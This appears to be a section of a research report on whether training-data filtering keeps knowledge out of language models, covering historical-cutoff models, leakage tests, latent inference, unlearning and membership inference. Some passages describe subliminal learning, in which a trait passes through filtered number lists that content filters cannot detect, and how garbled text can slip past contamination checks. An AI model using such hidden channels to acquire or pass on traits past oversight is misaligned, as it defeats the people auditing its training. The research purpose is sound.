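*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data is more effective against harmful abilities when developers target broad fields of knowledge than when they target narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found signs of this in models that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. Compared with ordinary models, these were only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and a prompt containing a few bad examples misled them more easily.

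The suggested explanation is that a technical fact appears in few documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, needs no special information. A model can pick up such habits from a prompt, and some earlier researchers think it may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the models used to study toxicity were small, with 1.7 billion weights. If it is right, developers can't assume that filtering that works for virology will also keep a model from learning to deceive.

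### What developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford wrote in January 2026 that most leading AI companies used at least basic data filtering for safety, and in October Maiwald and colleagues described filtering as widely used in released models. Companies have said much less about how they do it. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several leading developers that had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result.

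*Fortune*'s "Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons" (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies could certainly do such work but were "incredibly secretive" about training. She thought they were protecting themselves against competitors and copyright claims.

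Anthropic has been more open about its experiments. But Chen and colleagues did not say whether the company uses their filter for the models it releases, and they left for later work the question of whether retraining would undo the effect of filtering.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" in its account of the safety work on the Beam model. The steps it lists are removing duplicate text, sexual and similar material, and personal information. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training data. A developer can therefore accurately report that it filtered out harmful content without having looked for text about weapons.

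## How much do models trained only on old text know of later events?

When a model trained on filtered text answers a question about viruses correctly, it is often hard to tell whether it worked out the answer, guessed it, or learned it from text the filter missed. Such leaks are much easier to recognise when the barrier is a date. If a model meant to be trained only on text from before 1931 can describe the United Nations, later text almost certainly got in.

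A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its developer intends to include no text in the training data. Sorting text by date looks easier than sorting it by topic, since most books print their year of publication, so models trained only on old text should be a fairly easy test of whether filtering can keep knowledge out.

Historians want such models because they might reproduce how people thought in a given period. Prompting a modern model to imitate the period would be far cheaper, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) reports that this works poorly. Expert readers judged only 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for a writer in 1914. With some models, up to a fifth of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the fact the model was not supposed to know.

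Fine-tuning a smaller model on real passages from the period raised the figure to 80%. But when experts had to pick the genuine passage out of four, they chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time. They also found it hard to say what fitted 1914, and often had to look things up.

### Talkie

Talkie, released in April 2026, has 13 billion weights and was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also built a filter that looks for anachronisms in n-grams (short runs of consecutive words). For example, "World War II" would be an anachronism in a book catalogued under 1905.

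Some knowledge of later events still got into talkie. When asked who was president in 1936 and what important laws he signed, it answered with Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so text from before then might have been enough to produce his name, but hardly the laws. The answer dated two of them, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935 instead of 1933.

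The announcement is inconsistent about which version gave this answer. A caption attributes it to the 13-billion-weight model, and the text to an earlier model with 7 billion weights. But the text also says that the larger model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reports that talkie doubts a second world war will happen. Someone who asked only about that would probably conclude that the model had no knowledge of later events.

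Levine and colleagues also measured the probability talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after the cutoff, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is good evidence that most later text stayed out of the training data. But the result is an average over many events, so leaked text about a few of them would barely change it.

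### How later text gets in

Later knowledge can leak into the training data because some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old ones contain introductions or footnotes that an editor added decades later. Nothing from 1930 was published digitally, so the texts have to be transcribed, which can also cause leaks. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Newer AI-based software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes adds made-up modern facts to the old text.

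Old books can also contain text that libraries and digitisers added later. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books that Harvard's library had digitised. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses and the names of later editors. Another team's earlier model, TimeCapsuleLLM, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

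The most serious gap the researchers found was in the publication dates. The Harvard catalogue gives a book's year of printing, but for a journal it may give the year of the first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes printed long afterwards. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and the researchers traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which the catalogue dated to 1789.

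### Modern models as teachers

Developers teach a model to converse by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers, usually written by present-day people or models. Talkie's makers took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. After the training, the smaller version answered in the style of internet lists.

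Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting each example answer to words and numbers that appeared in one passage from before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". If a passage about bees mentioned honey but not sugar, the answer could not mention sugar. A program checked every answer and threw out those that broke the rule.

For a set of 1,000 examples, Claude Opus wrote the questions and people reviewed them. For a larger set of 287,860, a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote the questions and a modern model discarded incoherent pairs. The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern models still influenced which examples TypewriterLM learned from. A model could also combine permitted words into a claim that nobody made in 1913, and the word check would not detect it.

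### A test on 2,344 events

To measure how much later information had reached the models, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They dropped any description that contained a year, then kept the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain correctly. They asked each historical model whether it knew of each event, what it was and when it happened.

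Gemini marked the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and a true fact that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the fact. In the table, "earlier" and "later" mean before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
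| Talkie, before chat training | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before chat training | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, small set of examples | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, large set of examples | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
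| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One of the 1,168 events (0.1%) was a strict leak. It was probably the founding of the International Labour Organization, which TypewriterLM correctly dated to 1919. Luo and colleagues have not yet found the source in the model's training text.

Chat training made talkie far better at recalling permitted events, and its relaxed leaks rose from three to nine. The table doesn't show whether Claude taught it some of the leaked facts, or whether the model already had them and chat training only made it better at answering questions.

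### What a score of zero rules out

Talkie's chat version gave no strictly correct answer about 1,025 later events. Suppose it had the same chance *p* of answering each one correctly. The chance of getting none right would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰²⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.29%. We can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate of correct answers on such questions is below about 0.3%. (Dividing three by the number of questions gives nearly the same figure.)

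But that bound applies to what talkie can recall, while the barrier was supposed to limit what got into its training data. Talkie recalled only 34.5% of the events it was allowed to know about. If it recalls leaked events equally well, up to about 0.85% of the later events, or roughly nine of the 1,025, could have got into the data.

The model talkie may well recall leaked events less often than permitted ones, because a permitted event probably appears in many of the training documents, while a leaked one might appear only in a single misdated journal. If talkie recalled leaked events a tenth as often, the upper limit would rise to about 8.5%.

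A zero means much less for weaker models. Before chat training, TypewriterLM recalled only 0.9% of permitted events, so by the same calculation more than a quarter of the later events could have leaked into its training data without producing a correct answer. TimeCapsuleLLM has the cleanest record in the table, but it recalled no permitted events under the strict standard, so its zero sets no limit on how much leaked.

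Talkie scored zero although its makers had already found leaks. In an earlier run of the same test, the chat version correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933, so repeating a question can change the result. The strict standard also misses leaked facts when the model gives the wrong date for them, as talkie did with Roosevelt's laws. TypewriterLM likewise dated the Czechoslovak republic to 27 November 1918, although the volume it apparently learned from gives 18 October.

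The test may also miss most of what leaks, because its questions are about major world events. A misdated volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, for example, presumably contains a lot about mining, which few of the questions cover.

### Searching the text instead

A developer who has kept the training text can search it for later material as well as question the model. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) did both for a small model of classical Chinese that was meant to know nothing written after 1840. The open collections of these texts give no publication dates, so Liu's first program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it correctly began to write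 the next name, which took effect in 1851.

Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort most of the books by date, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, Western years or modern scholars. A search for the same markers afterwards found almost nothing, but Liu points out that this proves only that the deletion rules ran.

Liu therefore searched again, using markers the rules had not relied on. The rules had only covered reigns from 1851 on, so they had missed fourteen dates from the 1840s, mostly in prefaces. One medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Japanese copyists and editors had added fifteen notes dated between 1841 and 1928. At least four whole books appeared to be too late, although they made up only 0.05% of the text.

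None of Liu's tests of the model revealed any of this. The main test used a chronicle to compare the model's surprise at each year's events with a modern model's. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. To see what the test could detect, Liu trained smaller models with and without an extra 2.7% of text from later court records and books. The extra text cut the rise from 33% to 16%. The test can therefore detect a leak of that size, but the four late books contain only about a fiftieth as much text.

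The chronicle test also showed that the model's knowledge faded from the 1820s, well before the official cutoff. The records of the reign that began in 1821 were too late to include because court historians did not compile them until 1856. A cutoff is therefore the latest date a model's knowledge should reach, but that knowledge may end earlier.

### A new model for every year

Economists need models with recent cutoffs. To test whether a language model could have predicted the 2008 crash from the news early that year, for example, they need one trained only on text from before the crash. The training data of a model built today includes accounts of the crash, so a correct answer proves little. Economists call this problem lookahead bias.

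He, Lv and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* with two families of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. They asked the ChronoBERT models to name the winners of six presidential elections. Only the 2020 version correctly named the winner of an election after its cutoff, answering Donald Trump for 2024. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to name recent or famous presidents. That seems right, since nobody in 2020 could have written about the result, so a correct answer does not always mean that later information leaked into the training data.

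The same team's *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested chat versions of ChronoGPT on six major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the release of ChatGPT. The models got 76 of 80 answers right for events before their cutoff and none of 76 for events after it. Those 76 wrong answers came from putting the same six questions to closely related models, so they are much weaker evidence than wrong answers to 76 different questions, which would put the upper limit on the rate of correct answers at about 4% (three divided by 76). He, Lv and colleagues report no evidence of leakage, but warn that scanned documents may carry wrong dates and that GPT-4.1, which screened the chat examples, may have made mistakes.

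The 1999 model completed a list of presidents with "Obama", but this doesn't show that it knew of later events. The question was about the 2020 election and listed the three previous presidents, so Obama's name was already in the context.

Web pages can be dated more safely, by when a web crawler saved them. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorted pages this way to train twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A page saved in 2015 may be twenty years old, but it can't contain news from 2016, so this method avoids the problem TypewriterLM had with journals. Dated revisions of Wikipedia offer similar protection. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the earlier TiMaGPT models were trained on these revisions and on news text.

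Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with up to 4 billion weights, on dated web text. They write in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that such models eliminate leakage "by construction". Talkie's makers also called models like theirs free of contamination "by construction", in the announcement that reported Talkie's leaks. The claim is more convincing for saved web pages than for scanned library books, at least for pretraining, but fine-tuning examples still have to be checked separately.

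Researchers disagree about how much knowing the future helps. Yan and colleagues had their models judge whether headlines from 2014 to 2024 were good or bad for a company's shares, and simulated trading on the answers. Judging each year's headlines with the model from the year before gave a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.20, while using the 2024 model for every year gave 3.65. The 2024 model also did slightly better on general tests, but Yan and colleagues doubt that better training data explains the gap.

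Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage for their own final model. But when Yan and colleagues ran the headline test on Kelly's models, the final version scored higher, by 3.52 to 3.37, so the disagreement probably comes from how each team turned news into trades. Yan's team asked the models for a verdict on each headline and traded the next day, while Kelly's team fed the models' internal representations of a month's news into a formula that chose the portfolio.

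## Can hidden knowledge be worked out from what remains?

TypewriterLM would probably not have learned about Czechoslovakia from a series on mining if the publication dates had been correct. But better records don't help when a person or a model works out a missing fact from permitted material.

### Guessing who wrote an anonymous paper

Many academic conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, who might otherwise favour famous researchers. But a reviewer who knows the field may still recognise the authors from the paper's topic, method and references.

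Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, measured how often reviewers identified authors at three software conferences in 2016. The review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew who any of the authors were, and asked those who did to guess. A guess counted as correct if it named at least one of the actual authors.

| Conference | Reviews with a correct guess | Accuracy when reviewers guessed | Papers with at least one correct guess |
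|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 9.8% | 72.1% | 24.6% |
| OOPSLA | 25.6% | 85.3% | 50.0% |
| PLDI | 19.1% | 74.1% | 44.1% |

Most reviewers offered no guess, but those who did were usually right. The last column is much higher than the first because every paper had at least three reviewers and only one of them had to recognise an author. The true figures could be even higher, since a reviewer who recognised someone could leave the question blank. Le Goues and colleagues had helped run the conferences and already supported anonymous review.

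At ASE, reviewers also explained their guesses. They cited the paper's topic 75 times and an obvious giveaway, such as a reference to the authors' own earlier work or code, 31 times. In another 24 cases the reviewer had read a draft or heard a talk, which is ordinary prior exposure. The topic remains even after authors remove the giveaways. Some papers were also much easier to recognise than others. At PLDI, 13% of papers accounted for 40% of the guesses.

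Software can identify authors better than most reviewers can, at least when it chooses from a fixed list. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a large public archive of research papers, then tested it on new ones with the authors' names removed. Choosing among 2,070 candidates, it correctly named one of a paper's authors 73% of the time. The first 512 words were enough for it to get more than 60% right. Authors' references to their own papers raised its accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, so leaving them out would help hide who wrote a paper, but the program would probably still identify many authors.

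The program's task was easier than a reviewer's in one respect, because every paper had an author on the program's list of candidates and the program had been trained on about a hundred papers by each of them. It could not have identified a student who had never published before, although it might have identified the student's supervisor.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how well secrecy protected the design of nuclear weapons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve with only unclassified information. It hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a weapon. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn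 left in 1966.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, the three men had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. The laboratory's managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow or surprised look would give something away. A clean room's monitor likewise worries that answers to the clean team's questions will reveal too much, but few clean rooms guard against facial expressions.

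The physicists finished their design after nearly three years. Nobody built it, but Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The government has confirmed that the experiment relied on unclassified sources and succeeded, but it has kept most of the details secret, including the list of unclassified publications the physicists consulted. That list would save a newcomer a great deal of work by showing which few items in a library matter.

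The experiment is good evidence that the design could be worked out, but it was a single attempt by unusually able people. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and unlike the wartime designers they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their report has a section on possible security leaks in the laboratory and in published work, but the details remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much guarded information reached them. A design is also not enough to build a weapon, because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

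### Inference from scattered examples

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) used harmless puzzles to test whether a language model could make a similar inference during training. Even if a developer deletes every statement of a fact, the remaining documents may still contain hints about it.

In one puzzle, researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about its distance and direction from other cities. One example put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which places it on a large circle. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which will usually cross the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. No single statement identified Paris, and the researchers left out every city within 2,000 kilometres of it so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

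They then asked the model what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in its context and no written working. Across ten fine-tuned models and five hidden cities, the answer was right 56% of the time. The models could often also choose the city's country and a typical food. Nobody knows whether the models did anything like the geometry with circles.

When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the statements in its context and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed. So the models probably worked out the city during training, without writing down any reasoning.

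The ability was unreliable. Given pairs of inputs and outputs, the models could state most of the simple arithmetic rules behind them, but they struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules, the models did badly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles the researchers gave to both. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning.

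The setup also favored the models. They had about 5,000 examples for each city, with no unrelated text mixed in, and they already knew a great deal about Paris. They only had to attach a new name to a familiar place. Reconstructing a method that appears nowhere in the training data would be much harder.

Later experiments give mixed results on what happens as models grow. For *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues added facts about invented creatures to the ordinary training text of models with up to 7 billion weights. The creatures fell into groups that shared properties, but the text never named the groups. After reading that one creature had a new property, the models gave its closest relative a higher probability of having that property than of having properties of more distant creatures.

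This tendency was stronger in models that had first been trained on more ordinary text, but weaker in larger models trained on the same facts. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models can memorise the separate facts quickly and so have less need to find the pattern. Developers usually increase both size and training data, so this experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger in their largest models.

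Combining two known facts is a simpler kind of inference. To say who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, a model needs her birth year and then that year's winner. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses this example to explain reasoning that a model does without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni and Korbak, 2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts learned separately, but could succeed when one was real.

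Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that more recent models can link two or even three real facts without writing out the steps. Evans calls these results a notable update on earlier work. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) nevertheless describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them. That gap matters less if the user lets the model write out its reasoning, because it can then find the birth year first and use it to find the winner.

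These links also make unlearning harder. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that seemed to have lost the fact that Oxford Properties owned Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. The model still retained the facts that Oxford owned a second company and that this company owned Brookfield Place, so the missing fact could be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to deduce the fact from what the model retains. To meet it, the developer would also have to remove at least one of the two supporting facts, even though both are harmless. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), widely used tests of unlearning don't check for this kind of reconstruction.

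### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything else. The researcher then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without mentioning cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may name cats far more often than before.

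The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes, but a filter that checks what a text is about can't detect this. If the student started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, training it to imitate those numbers tends to push its weights in the same direction as the teacher's and so give it the same preference.

Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that teacher and student began with the same weights, and they found no transfer between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that some transfer can happen without shared starting weights, though it is usually much weaker. They used small models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than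 any control did, and those students typically exceeded their own control by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, and those students typically exceeded their own control by 0.8 points.

Studies of larger models find that a shared base model matters, but they differ on whether any transfer occurs without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of Qwen trained on those sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on them did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo.

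Subliminal learning is also sensitive to how researchers train and question the student. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually faded when they changed the instructions at the start of the student's context between training and testing. It disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect while adjusting every weight of a small model, so the add-on isn't essential.

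In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. They trained a teacher model to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

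The student could already count letters to some extent. To test a skill that was new to it, the researchers used an arbitrary mathematical function with four inputs and four outputs. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were useless. It learned part of the function only when the researchers also gave it the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

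There is therefore little evidence so far that ordinary text can secretly pass on a difficult new skill. A developer who trains a filtered model on text from an unfiltered copy of the same model has more reason to worry than one who uses text from an unrelated model. Talkie faces less of this risk because its chat training relied on Claude, an unrelated model.

### Talkie's Python programs

Talkie's training text was meant to stop at 1930, before digital computers existed. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on this text could write Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years later. They put several example programs in each model's context, then gave it a hundred tries at a new problem.

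The models solved a few problems, far fewer than matching models trained on the modern web did. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program already in the context. In the best example, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

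Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, since old books contain plenty of arithmetic and ciphers. But in a hundred tries, even a model that made the right change only 3% of the time would have about a 95% chance of getting it right at least once.

The examples supplied Python's rules, which Talkie could not have worked out from old books because the language's designers could have chosen different words and symbols. At most, it learned from the books the general idea that subtracting undoes adding. Performance on the test improved slowly with model size.

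### Which knowledge is likely to stay out

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared knowledge that fits with the rest of a model's training data and knowledge that does not. They trained small models only on chess games in which nobody was in check. They then gave the models positions from other games where a player had just been put in check, and had them rank the legal replies. The models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models that had learned from checks in the usual way.

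The models had learned from other positions much of what makes a move good, but the rule that a player must deal with a check was harder to infer. In a related experiment, a model that had replies to check in its input but was never trained to predict them put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check.

When trained on the missing replies, such models learned the rule with less than 1% of the data a new model would need, or up to 7.5% counting some warm-up training. The researchers also taught them a false rule, made by shuffling the names of the moves. A new model learned both rules about equally fast, but models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the true one, because what they knew no longer helped.

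They found the same pattern with capital cities in a model with 7 billion weights. Late in training, the model needed twelve times as much text to learn a shuffled list of capitals as to learn the real one, compared with 1.3 times for a new model. The researchers left the capitals in the text but did not train the model to predict them, so this is weaker evidence about filtering than deleting them would have given. Even so, the result shows that an arbitrary fact can leave traces elsewhere. For example, the capital of France did not have to be Paris, but much of what has been written about France would be odd if it were Lyon.

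Removal is therefore most likely to last for arbitrary facts that leave no such traces. Nobody, however clever, could have used the genuine entries in Rural's telephone directory to work out the four subscribers that the company invented. Likewise, if a filter removes every copy of a random password, a more capable model will be no better at guessing it.

Knowledge that follows from general principles is much harder to keep out. NEC's engineer wrote code similar to Intel's because the task left few choices, and Livermore's physicists could rely on published physics. Removing the principles too would deprive the model of much of its useful knowledge.

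Many subjects contain both kinds of knowledge. In another of Marosi and Antal's experiments, a model trained on only 3% of the usual amount of text about the programming language Rust. Once the rest became available, it closed half the gap in accuracy with about 2% of the training an unfiltered model needed to reach the same level. Rust has its own arbitrary vocabulary but shares many ideas with other programming languages, which the model had already learned. Talkie had no such background, and even when given examples, it managed only one-line programs and small edits.

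Hazardous science is probably mixed in the same way. A model may be able to use the textbooks left in its training data to work out why a process should succeed, but not which of many plausible versions researchers found to work after months of trial and error. Filtering is more likely to keep out those results, as long as no remaining document mentions them.

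## How could anyone show that a model never learned something?

A developer who has filtered out laboratory results like these may have to convince a regulator or a judge that the model never learned them. Suppose someone posts a bakery's secret rye bread recipe online, and a developer says that its model never learned the recipe. The developer could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

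| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The page was not in the training data | The complete training data, and proof that the model trained on nothing else |
| Nothing equivalent was in the data, such as a translation | A search by meaning as well as by wording |
| The model can't produce the recipe | Thorough questioning, and a failed attempt to bring the recipe back by brief retraining |
| The model's answers don't depend on the page | A comparison with a model trained without it, or a mathematical guarantee about the training method |

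Whether a model saw a page doesn't settle whether it knows what the page says. It might read the page once and retain nothing useful, or never see it and still work out the recipe from many other pages, much as GPT-3.5 worked out that City 50337 was Paris.

### Searching the training data

Developers already search their data for one kind of forbidden text, the questions they will later use to test the model. They usually look for n-grams that a document shares with a question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. The developers acknowledge that this search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

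Such a search can miss a great deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents of test questions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. Software found the training texts closest in meaning to each question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the problem in each text would be enough to solve the test question.

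They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming contests. They then tried the standard filters on the matching pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the contest pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

The true overlap is probably larger, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining text. One MBPP exercise asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which almost any large collection of Python will contain. No developer could honestly claim that the data held nothing equivalent for ordinary skills like this. A rare laboratory method should have far fewer equivalents, though a search for exact wording could still miss them.

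Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that a model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages that each model could finish perfectly after seeing the first half. They found 151,598 such passages for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted every exact copy of the collected passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages.

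When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers traced a handful of the remaining passages and each time found a near copy in the original data that n-gram matching had missed, so the models had not reinvented the text. The researchers had defined a copy too narrowly, as Deutsche Bank had done with research in process.

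A dishonest developer could exploit that gap. Liu and colleagues took a recent text of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 garbled versions, in some cases replacing about half the tokens with random ones. No version shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word after fine-tuning on these versions.

### Inferring what a model has read

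Outsiders usually can't search the training data, because companies keep it secret. With *membership inference*, they try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in that data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this for commercial classifiers. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on records it was trained on from its predictions on other records.

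A language model tends to predict a text slightly better after training on it. But it also predicts a nursery rhyme better than a tax table, whether or not it was trained on either. The stronger tests therefore compare the model with *reference models*, which are similar models trained without the text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to find out how well a test can tell whether a model trained on a given text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, and scored 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion weights. They also found no correlation between how easily the test identified a text and how easily they could extract it from the model, so a model that can't recite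 a page may still have trained on it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement of the error rates in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer publishes both the training data and the order in which it was used in training. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. Then they repeated the last stage of training, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. Their reference model came from the developer's own run, which was otherwise the same, so it was a closer match than any real investigator would have.

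The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained once on the chosen document and a search found no sign that it had seen the document before. In 85.4% of these pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the chosen document than for its partner. But when Banaei and colleagues set the test to flag only 1% of unseen documents by mistake, it caught just 3.8% of the seen ones. Allowing for random noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%, although the figure for scientific papers was only 12.5%.

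A clean result is therefore almost no evidence that a document was absent from the training data. If an investigator starts with a 50% probability that the document was included, the 3.8% detection rate means that 96.2% of seen documents and 99% of unseen ones would pass the test, so a pass lowers that probability only to 49.3%. At the 31.4% rate, it falls to 41%. The test works much better on repeated documents. It caught 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times, and at that rate a pass would lower the probability to about 18%, though the rate comes from only about 100 papers.

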